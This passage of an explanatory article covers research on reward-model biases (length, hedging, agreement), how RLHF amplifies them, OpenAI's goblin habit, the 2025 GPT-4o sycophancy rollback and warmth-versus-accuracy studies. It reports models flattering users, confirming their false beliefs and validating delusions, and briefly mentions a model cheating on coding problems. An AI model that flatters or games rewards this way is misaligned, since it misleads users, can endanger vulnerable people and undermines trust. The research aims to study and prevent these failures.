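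To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the scores that a reward model gave the two answers in each training pair as it learned. For most pairs, the two scores stayed almost equal, so the model had learned little from them. The pairs it separated clearly were mostly ones in which the longer answer was labeled as better. When it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher. A small number of easy pairs may therefore have strongly influenced the scores.

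This would also explain why balancing the data didn't always help. When the researchers removed pairs from RLCD so that longer and shorter answers won equally often at each difference in length, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

### How much of the gain from RLHF was length?

The last row of the table comes from comparing answers of similar length. Singhal and colleagues grouped answers from before and after RLHF into 20-token length bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band. On WebGPT it hardly rose, so almost all of the gain came from longer answers.

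That figure is a little unreliable, because few WebGPT answers from before training were as long as those from after it. The researchers therefore repeated the training with a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the lengths closer together. The share not due to length was then 15% on WebGPT, 57% on Stack and 19% on RLCD. Stack's share may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before training.

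The researchers next replaced the learned reward with one that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. As a further comparison, they drew eight answers from the untrained model and kept the longest. Automated annotators compared each method's answers with ordinary answers from the starting model:

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
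| RLHF with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. The annotators may have favored length themselves, but that can't fully explain the result, because on WebGPT and RLCD, picking the longest of eight answers produced longer answers than length-only training did, and those answers won less often.

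Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. If so, rewarding length also improved the content. The experiment shows that these learned rewards were barely more useful for training than a token count, but not that RLHF only adds words.

These results describe small models from 2023. Developers have since curated their preference data to reduce length bias.

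### Biases in newer reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent reward models, three from the Skywork family and one from Ai2, and an older one based on the DeBERTa model. The test questions had known answers and came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MMLU (57 academic subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with plausible wrong answers) and BigBench (a mixture of reasoning tasks).

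For the length test, a language model wrote three solutions to each mathematics problem: a correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one of similar length (184 words), and a wordier version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the short or the wordy version. The table also gives the results of two other tests.

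| Reward model | Correct answer chosen, short | Correct answer chosen, wordy | Accuracy lost when the correct answer was hedged | Agreed with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
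| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |

DeBERTa could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were equally long, but it usually picked the correct one when it was longer. The newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to choose an incorrect solution when the correct one was wordy. Fein and colleagues think that the effort to remove length bias from the training data overcorrected.

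They did not train the same reward model with and without the curated data, so this explanation is untested. They also describe checking the short solutions but not the wordy rewrites. The small model that wrote the rewrites could have introduced mistakes, in which case some of the newer models' lower scores were deserved.

The direction of a length bias also depends on the test. On RewardBench 2, a broad collection of prompts and answers, all four newer models tended to score longer answers higher, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. That comparison mixes different prompts, and some prompts call for longer answers. When each model scored 64 answers to the same prompt from AlpacaEval, the correlations were only −0.06 to 0.13. A developer who looked only at the RewardBench 2 correlations might correct a bias that hardly affects the choice between two answers to the same prompt.

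To test hedging, the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer. This lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. A small penalty for hedging could be reasonable, because a confident correct answer is more useful than a hedged one, but the penalty was often large enough to rank a correct answer below a wrong one. On the mathematics questions, Skywork Llama scored the hedged correct answer above the confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

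Hedging a wrong answer should raise its score, because the hedge warns the reader that it may be wrong. But on the same questions, the four newer models scored the hedged version higher in fewer than 6% of cases. The Ai2 model, however, scored the hedged version higher 63% of the time on PlausibleQA.

To test for agreement bias, Fein and colleagues added a line to the question in which the user suggested an answer. They counted only questions that the reward model had judged correctly without the suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favored agreeing with it in 24% to 63% of cases. This bias concerns substance, but it can enter the reward in the same way as a length bias. Lamparth and colleagues cite research in which matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of human preference.

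Finally, the researchers tested whether reward models prefer the writing style of particular language models. For 4,800 answers by 24 models, they measured how predictable each answer was to one language model, compared with the median for nine others. Text that is unusually predictable to a model resembles what that model would write. The correlations between this measure and the reward were weak, averaging about 0.1 in absolute value, which corresponds to about 1% of the variation in how the answers ranked.

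Some individual correlations were stronger. All five reward models gave higher scores to text typical of Qwen 2.5 7B, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. The smallest Skywork model's scores had a slightly negative correlation (−0.05) with the style of its own base model, so the reward models didn't simply favor the models they were built from. The test can't rule out that text typical of Qwen 2.5 7B was also better, which would justify some of the higher reward.

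Fein and colleagues reduced the length and hedging biases by removing a single direction from a reward model's internal signals. This didn't work well for agreement, and they don't expect it to work for model style. They didn't train any chat models with these rewards, so their results don't show how much of each bias a chat model would pick up.

### How training amplifies a small gap

As in the Everest example, a chat model can in theory end up with a much stronger preference than the raters had. The drift penalty in RLHF is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref). Here π is an answer's probability under the new model, and π_ref is its probability under the starting, or reference, model.

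At the best trade-off, reward − β log(π/π_ref) has to be the same for every answer. Otherwise, moving a little probability from one answer to another would improve the total. Rearranging gives the optimal policy:

π*(answer) = π_ref(answer) × e^(reward/β) / Z

Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. It cancels in the ratio of two answers' probabilities, so training multiplies that ratio by e^(difference in reward/β).

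Take two answers that are equally good and equally likely at the start, where one scores 0.5 points higher only because of its formatting. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.5 means that raters would choose the formatted answer about 62% of the time. The optimal model's choice depends on β:

| β | Odds in favor of the formatted answer | How often the model gives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
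| 0.5 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 148 to 1 | 99.3% |

When β is 1, the model uses the formatting as often as the raters would choose it. Smaller values exaggerate the raters' preference. When β is 0.1, the model uses the formatting almost every time, even if the raters only mildly prefer it.

The formula amplifies the total difference in reward, so a large enough reward for correctness can outweigh style. Suppose the plain answer is correct, the formatted one is wrong, and the reward model gives 0.5 points for formatting. If it gives 0.6 points for correctness, the plain answer scores 0.1 higher, and with β at 0.1 the chat model gives the wrong answer 27% of the time. If it gives only 0.4 points for correctness, the wrong answer scores 0.1 higher, and the chat model gives it 73% of the time. A small error in the reward for correctness can therefore change which answer the chat model usually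 gives.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) note in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that limited model capacity and computing power keep real training from reaching this optimum. The formula treats each answer's probability as something training can set separately, but a chat model uses the same weights for all its answers. Training also reinforces only the answers the model tries, so a high-scoring style it almost never uses may go undiscovered.

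In their experiments, Singhal and colleagues normally used a penalty of 0.04, for which the formula would turn a reward gap of 0.5 into odds of more than 250,000 to 1. Their WebGPT model's answers grew from an average of 100 tokens to 230, which is a large change but far from that extreme. Tripling the penalty reduced the average to 120 tokens. On RLCD, tripling the penalty made no useful difference, with answers averaging 97 tokens, compared with 94 under the weaker penalty.

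### When a small tilt grows

Shapira and colleagues worked out when optimization makes a behavior more common. They studied agreement with a user's false belief, but their result applies to any feature of an answer, such as headings or a cheerful tone. Under the optimal policy, agreement increases if the average of e^(reward/β) is higher among the starting model's agreeing answers than among its correcting answers, and decreases if it is lower.

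With a large β, this depends mainly on which group has the higher average reward. With a small β, the highest-scoring answers in each group dominate the averages, and the direction can reverse. If the starting model almost never agrees with false beliefs, a modest amount of optimization has little to amplify.

A similar rule holds for best-of-N, in which a developer draws N answers from a model and keeps the one with the highest reward. The model doesn't change, but a larger N selects more strongly for reward. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so even a tiny gap can matter if it is consistent. Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and each of these scores 0.01 points higher than every correcting answer. The best of four answers will then agree 94% of the time, because a correction is kept only if all four answers are corrections. RLHF with β at 0.1 would raise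 agreement only to about 52%, because its effect depends on the size of the gap.

But a higher average reward for agreement doesn't guarantee that agreement will keep growing. The following invented example uses the same idea as a proof in the paper. Half of the answers agree, and all of these score 1. Of the correcting answers, 90% are clumsy and score 0, while 10% are excellent and score 3. The correcting answers average only 0.3, so the reward is tilted toward agreement. This is how often best-of-N would choose an agreeing answer:

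| Answers drawn (N) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing answer chosen | 50% | 70% | 77% | 66% | 44% | 19% |

With a few draws, an agreeing answer usually beats the clumsy corrections, but with many draws an excellent correction is likely to turn up and win. The optimal RLHF policy shows the same reversal, agreeing 55% of the time when β is 2 and 15% when β is 0.5. A developer who tested only best-of-4 would expect more optimization to increase agreement, though here it would eventually reduce it. If the rare high-scoring answers were flattering ones instead, more optimization would eventually favor flattery, and a test with only a few draws would miss the problem.

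### From raters' choices to the tilt

Shapira and colleagues also connect the tilt to the preference data. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one affect it directly. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the tilt depends on the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins, not simply on which kind of answer wins more often.

Suppose agreeing answers win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of these comparisons, but are so bad in the remaining tenth that they win only 1% of the time. Overall they win 54% of the comparisons. The average log-odds, however, are

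0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) = −0.095

so the average reward favors correction. A simple count of wins, whether for agreement or for longer answers, can therefore give the wrong idea of what a reward model will learn.

Raters might favor agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the people who write the prompts also judge the answers, as Arena's voters do, but haven't tested this.

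They tested how often reward models favor agreement with the user, using factual questions to which a user had added a wrong guess ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure") or an objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model was instructed to agree with the user in 64 answers and to correct the user in another 64. Three open reward models scored the answers, and the agreeing ones had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

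The researchers then applied best-of-N to a different chat model. As N increased, the model agreed with the user more often on the prompts with a tilt toward agreement and less often on the others. More optimization therefore made it more accurate on some questions and more sycophantic on others, which an overall average could hide. They also compared this model with a version that had gone through RLHF, which was more sycophantic.

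The reward models were fairly old and small, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, and companies often use much larger ones. Some of the extra reward for agreeing with the user may also have been a reward for sounding pleasant. The instruction to agree tends to produce encouraging answers and the instruction to correct more critical ones, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or tone.

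## Can rewarding one personality change the whole model?

Developers can reward length and agreement by accident. They reward a personality's style on purpose, but doing so can still have unintended effects because the model uses the same weights in every conversation. In 2026, OpenAI concluded that a reward for one optional ChatGPT personality had made its models mention goblins even in conversations that didn't use that personality. In 2025, it had withdrawn an update that made ChatGPT flatter users.

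### How developers train a personality

To train a personality, developers need a written description of it, example answers that fit the description, and a reward or label that favors matching answers. Maiya and colleagues, who published every step of their method, began with about ten first-person statements for each persona. The statements for the humorous persona included "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".

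A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered a set of questions with these statements in its system prompt. The small model answered the same questions in its usual manner. For each question, the researchers labeled the in-character answer as better, whether or not it was more accurate. They then trained the small model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answers more likely without a separate reward model.

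Next, the small model wrote more training text about its new character. The text consisted of 10,000 reflections, such as a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and 2,000 conversations between two copies of the model. One easygoing version of Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

Maiya and colleagues wanted to change the models' default manner, and the trained models usually stayed in character even when a user told them to drop any role-play and answer naturally. The three models also became more alike. The average correlation between their preferences among about 150 traits rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three had learned the "loving" persona.

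The researchers report little or no loss of general ability, except with the malevolent persona, which was instructed to give misleading advice. Most scores for the two benevolent personas they tested support this. But with both of them, Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to about 47.5%. Qwen also gained more than 10 points on a test of commonsense reasoning.

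### The goblin case

ChatGPT offered several personalities, including "Nerdy", which OpenAI wanted to appear only when a user chose it. Its system prompt described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and called for playful language. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI gave the model an extra reward for matching this personality, but only when the Nerdy prompt was present.

According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), users complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar after its launch in November 2025. OpenAI checked the model's verbal habits and included "goblin" and "gremlin" because a safety researcher had come across both. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming.

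Mentions of goblins rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they appeared. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's prompt could explain some of this difference, since it asks for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also talk more about fantasy games.

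To see whether training was involved, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare the model's answers to the same tasks during reinforcement learning. In 76.2% of the datasets examined, the Nerdy reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers without them. Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences in topic, but answers containing these words are probably more playful in other ways too, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. OpenAI could have tested the effect of the word itself by changing "little goblin" to "little problem" and rescoring the answer, but it doesn't report doing so. It also doesn't report how much higher the scores were.

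OpenAI then tracked how often the words appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To illustrate with invented rates (OpenAI published only the comparison), mentions might have tripled from 1% to 3% of Nerdy answers and from 0.01% to 0.03% of the others. This would happen if training raised a word's log-odds by the same amount under every prompt, since that multiplies a rare word's frequency by about the same factor.

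OpenAI thinks that training on model-written answers then made the habit stronger. The reward favored a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mentioned goblins, so the model mentioned them more often. OpenAI used answers written by its models as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate sample answers, and the next answers mentioned goblins even more. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, but most mentions of frogs were relevant.

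OpenAI measured some of these steps and inferred others:

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| The Nerdy reward favored answers with creature words | Measured in the audit |
| Mentions rose in training, with and without the Nerdy prompt | Measured |
| The Nerdy reward caused the rise without the prompt | Inferred from the similar increases |
| GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data contained creature words | Measured by a search |
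| Reused answers strengthened the habit | Inferred |

Testing the third step requires comparing two training runs that are identical except for the Nerdy reward, and OpenAI doesn't report such a comparison. Without one, we can't rule out that another reward that also favored whimsical language caused part of the rise. Outsiders can't check this because OpenAI released none of the answers, reward scores or absolute rates.

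OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favored goblins and filtered out examples containing creature words. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did outside the Nerdy personality.

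OpenAI employees noticed the habit as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, and the company added an instruction to Codex's prompt. Willison (2026) quoted it the day before OpenAI explained the problem: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures", unless they are clearly relevant. According to Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*, the instruction was in code that OpenAI had made public, so outsiders can verify at least this part. The instruction only suppresses the habit, and OpenAI published a command for users who want to remove the instruction.

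### Does a trained habit always spread?

In an experiment modeled on the goblin case, the habit spread only under some conditions. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins. They put the same system prompt before every training example, then tested the models under that prompt and others. One of the prompts was the opening line of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt.

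The researchers did the same with sycophancy. In those training examples, a user correctly found the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the model praised and confirmed the answer. In the test, the user's answer was wrong, and the researchers counted how often the model still confirmed it.

The table shows how often each behavior appeared, in percent, for each training method. The persona figures are averages over three persona prompts.

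| Training | Goblins, same persona | Goblins, other prompts | Sycophancy, same persona | Sycophancy, other prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a persona prompt only | 63.8 | 0.4 | 67.1 | 46.1 |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2 | 46.4 | 60.5 | 52.3 |
| With no system prompt, then with a persona | 72.8 | 68.0 | 77.5 | 70.8 |

When the model learned to mention goblins from persona training alone, it almost never mentioned them under other prompts. But if it had already learned the habit without a system prompt, the same persona training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. OpenAI's feedback loop could have created similar conditions if the company reused answers that mentioned goblins as examples of ordinary conversation and then trained the Nerdy personality again.

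Sycophancy spread much more easily. Even when the researchers trained the model to be sycophantic only under a persona, it confirmed 46.1% of wrong answers under other prompts. Some of this tendency may predate the training. Still, the training examples contained only deserved praise, and the model confirmed wrong answers as well.

Zhao and colleagues argue that behavior trained under some prompts spreads more than under others because the model has a default persona that influences it in every context. If a training prompt produces a persona close to the default, training changes the default too. To test this, they measured how far each prompt shifted the model's internal signals from their usual state, then trained 120 models on four behaviors. The larger the shift, the less the trained behavior appeared under other prompts (the average correlation was 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama).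 The prompt "You are a helpful assistant" barely shifted the signals, and behavior trained under it spread widely.

They also found a way to limit the habit's spread to other prompts. While training the model to mention goblins under the helpful-assistant prompt, they penalized it for changing its answers when there was no system prompt. Goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 39.4% to 4.5% in Qwen and from 50.5% to 6.1% in Llama, but didn't fall under the training prompt. Mixing the original model's ordinary answers into the training data worked about as well.

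The goblin experiments used supervised fine-tuning on small models, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning on a far larger one. Zhao and colleagues tried the penalty with reinforcement learning to stop a model from cheating on coding problems. The penalty almost eliminated cheating under both the training prompt and the others, so a developer who wants to keep a personality under its own prompt can't yet be sure that the penalty would preserve it there.

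### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the update was meant to make the default personality more intuitive, but the company relied too much on short-term user feedback and the model became "overly supportive but disingenuous". The model validated people's doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* describes a case in which the model praised the clarity and self-trust of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions.

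OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company combines several rewards during reinforcement learning, each with its own weight. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

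OpenAI did not publish the reward weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. In it, the main reward scores an honest reply 0.5 points above a flattering one, while the user-feedback reward scores the flattering reply 1 point higher. If the main reward makes up 80% of the total, the honest reply leads by 0.2 points. If it makes up 60%, the flattering reply leads by 0.1 points, and reinforcement learning can turn a small lead into a strong habit. OpenAI's explanation is also partly inference, since the company calls it an "early assessment" and says that user feedback "likely" amplified the problem.

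Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good. People also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gives it to a small share of users. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone, but OpenAI says none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It went ahead with the release because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

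Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. Three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the new version's sycophancy. Four said that users in the A/B test had preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back each day.

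By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these included the restored one. OpenAI kept the restored version to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

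Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases show why excessive agreement from a chatbot is more serious than an unwanted mention of a goblin. But they don't measure the harm from the April update, which was available for only a few days, or establish how many of the crises ChatGPT caused.

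OpenAI then changed its release process. It said it would treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results were good. It began adding sycophancy tests, gave more weight to hands-on testing, and planned to let some volunteers try updates early. It also promised to announce even subtle changes and to let users choose among several default personalities, which later included one called Nerdy.

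### Which checks would have caught each habit?

OpenAI could have caught the model's habit of mentioning goblins early by giving the old and new models the same prompts and listing the words whose frequency had risen most. This wouldn't have required knowing in advance which words to look for. *The goblins are the paperclips*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that people noticed this habit because it involved one searchable noun. The post predicts that most habits that spread from one setting to another will be harder to see, such as a change in how a model frames ambiguous questions.

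A word count would be much less useful for detecting sycophancy. It might show that the model used "brilliant" more often, but not whether users deserved the praise. A test with false beliefs, like the one Shapira and colleagues used, would work better. But many of the worst GPT-4o replies concerned plans and feelings, where there is no correct answer to check against. In such cases, a tester could, for example, present the same business plan once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and check whether the model's opinion changes.

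The A/B test was unlikely to reveal the flattery because it measured approval partly through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. If users tend to approve of flattery, the training makes the model more flattering, which then looks like an improvement in the test. An A/B test probably wouldn't have revealed the goblins either, since a single "little goblin" is easy to like or ignore.

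People who used the models noticed both problems. With GPT-4o, the testers' doubts were too vague to outweigh good scores. In his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release, and says relying on qualitative judgments feels risky. With GPT-5.5, the employees could name the exact words, but the model had already learned them.

A sycophancy test helps only with sycophancy. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, a critical commentary on OpenAI's account, criticizes the company for testing for particular failures rather than for worrying behavior in general. It proposes a test for everything in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. This would have covered sycophancy, which the Model Spec already discouraged, but not the goblins, because nobody would have thought to write a rule about them. To find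 habits that nobody has predicted, a developer could compare the model's ordinary answers before and after adding a personality reward, and have people read the ones that changed most.

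## Does training a model to be warm make it less accurate?

After researchers trained five language models to sound warmer, the models gave more wrong answers, especially to users who were sad or mistaken. Others dispute how much of the drop in accuracy warmth caused, because training on the same conversations without changing their tone can also lower accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-4o update isn't clear evidence either way, because the company changed several things at once.

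### Making the models warmer

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) started with conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The researchers selected 1,617 of these conversations, containing 3,667 replies and balanced across several types of request. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style, with more empathy, validation and informal language, and told it to keep the meaning and factual accuracy exactly the same.

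The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals. Even if all 50 preserved the original content, as many as 6% of all the rewrites could have changed it, so the warm training data may have differed slightly from the originals in content as well as tone.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-4o on the warm replies. To check the effect on tone, they measured how much more probable each model's answers were after a phrase like "My friend said" than after one like "The stranger said". Human raters also found the fine-tuned models warmer.

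Each model then answered 500 questions from TriviaQA (general knowledge), 500 from TruthfulQA and 500 from MedQA (medical exam questions, reworded as if a user were asking about a relative). It also answered 125 prompts that tested whether it would promote disinformation such as conspiracy theories. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human ones.

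### How much accuracy fell

The original models were wrong 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the task. After warmth training, error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that controlled for differences between models and tasks.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks and false beliefs to the questions. In the Everest example, a user might write, "I'm feeling down today. At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Everest? I think it's 100 °C." The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals.

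| What the user added | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| How much the answer matters | 7.42 |
| The user's relationship with the chatbot | 6.55 |
| Any emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Anger and happiness did not significantly change the gap, so most of the effect of emotion came from sadness. When users expressed admiration or deference toward the model, the gap narrowed to 5.24 points.

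Even when the user stated no belief, the warm models' error rate was about 7 points higher than the originals'. So only about 4 of the 11 points in the false-belief row come from the user's belief swaying the warm models more than the originals.

The paper's abstract gives a larger increase, of 10 to 30 percentage points, without specifying the conditions. In the main text, the average increase exceeds 10 points only when users express sadness or state a false belief, and the highest average is 12.1, so the abstract's range can't describe the average effect on plain questions. The upper part of the range probably comes from individual models under the worst conditions. In a chart of three of the models, the scale for Qwen extends to a loss of 25 points, while the scale for GPT-4o ends at about 6.

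### Four checks on the cause

Fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, so Ibrahim and colleagues also tested the models on MMLU and GSM8K. The warm models scored about as well as the originals and refused harmful requests about as often, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. General damage is unlikely to explain the other four models' drop in accuracy. But MMLU is multiple-choice, so it could miss a problem that appears only when a model writes its answer freely.

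The warm models also wrote shorter answers, averaging 734 characters instead of 877, and shorter answers contained more errors. But the error rate rose by only 0.32 points for each 100-character reduction, so the 143-character difference would account for about half a point. After adjusting for length, the researchers still found a 6.99-point increase in the error rate.

To test whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would lower accuracy, the researchers also had the replies rewritten in a "cold" style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral, and trained Qwen, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models made fewer errors than the warm models in every condition, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions.

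This rules out the idea that training on these conversations lowers accuracy whatever the style of the replies. It doesn't prove that warmth caused the drop in accuracy, because the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways, such as how directly they stated the answer. The cold version of GPT-4o was also trained with a lower learning rate than the warm version.

Finally, the researchers used a system prompt to tell the three models to be warm, without changing their weights. Accuracy often fell here too, though less consistently than after fine-tuning. When users stated false beliefs, the losses reached 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama 70B. New training data can't explain these losses, because the models weren't trained further.

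Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn from human conversation that warm people avoid contradicting others. Human raters may also reward warmth over correctness. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested sometimes favored agreement with a user's mistake. The experiment does not directly support either explanation.

The effect could be larger in commercial chatbots, because companion apps may train on more emotional conversations than these experiments used. It could also be smaller, because large companies use more elaborate training methods and users may seldom express sadness, state a false belief and ask a factual question in the same message.

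### Training on the original replies

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the loss in accuracy occurs because the models are trained on long, varied conversations but tested on short factual questions. To measure this effect, they needed a model trained on the same conversations with no change of tone.

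They rebuilt the dataset from the same source and expanded it to 15,870 conversations. One version kept ChatGPT's original replies, and another used warm rewrites based on the earlier study's instructions. They trained three models with about 8 billion parameters on each version. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, on tests from the same four sources that Ibrahim and colleagues used. They used MASK, the source of the earlier study's disinformation prompts, to measure honesty under pressure.

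| Test | Llama 3.1, original replies | Llama 3.1, warm | Qwen3, original replies | Qwen3, warm | DeepSeek-R1, original replies | DeepSeek-R1, warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| TriviaQA | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| MedQA | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |
| MASK | −16 | −8 | +32 | +34 | −26 | −11 |

On the first three tests, the models lost an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 after training on the warm ones. Warmth therefore made almost no difference on average, although the warm versions of Llama and Qwen3 each lost 4 points more on TriviaQA. With 500 questions, a difference of that size could be due to chance. The MASK scores moved in opposite directions for different models and are hard to interpret.

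The loss from the original replies fits earlier work by Gudibande and colleagues, whose larger model scored lower on a knowledge test after training on ChatGPT conversations.

Shi and colleagues then tried training data that resembled the tests. They took 4,803 examples, mostly from the training portions of their evaluation datasets or related datasets, and had GPT-4o write two versions of the replies. One version was warm throughout. The other was "adaptive", with a direct tone for mathematics, a firm one for correcting users, a professional one for medicine and safety, and a warm one for emotional support.

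The warm models now lost at most 3 points on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA, but their MASK scores fell by 23 points for Llama, 9 for Qwen3 and 13 for DeepSeek-R1. All three adaptive models did better on MASK, by 7 to 29 points. Misplaced warmth may therefore still make a model less honest, even when the training data suit the tests. No version had a neutral tone throughout, so the experiment can't separate the harm of warmth from the benefit of a firm tone.

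These experiments are a weaker test of the claim about sycophancy. The researchers used questions about philosophy, research and politics in which the user first gives an opinion. The three models already sided with the user 94% to 96% of the time before any fine-tuning, so their scores had little room to get worse. Opinion questions also differ from the factual ones in the earlier study, where agreeing with the user was always a mistake.

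Shi and colleagues tested the effect of emotion by adding sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions. On TriviaQA, the remarks lowered the original Llama's score by 4 points and the warm version's by 5. They lowered the original DeepSeek-R1's score by 4 points and the warm version's by 1. In these results, warmth training didn't clearly make the models more sensitive to emotion, but these were the models trained on data similar to the test.

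### Can both results hold?

Ibrahim and colleagues' cold control was trained on replies rewritten to be cold, while Shi and colleagues' control was trained on the original replies. The results are compatible if training on the conversations themselves lowers accuracy, but a cold style raises it enough to hide the loss.

Suppose that training on the conversations lowers accuracy by 6 points whatever the tone, and that learning to be direct raises it by 6. The cold model would then be as accurate as the original, and the warm model would be 6 points less accurate even if warmth did no harm. The results would look the same if only warmth affected accuracy, lowering it by 6 points. Ibrahim and colleagues could have distinguished the two cases only by training a model on the original replies, which they didn't do.

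Cold Llama 70B made fewer errors than the original, which is some evidence that a cold style helps. But the gain would have to roughly cancel the loss in Qwen and GPT-4o too, which would be a coincidence. This explanation also can't account for the losses from warm system prompts.

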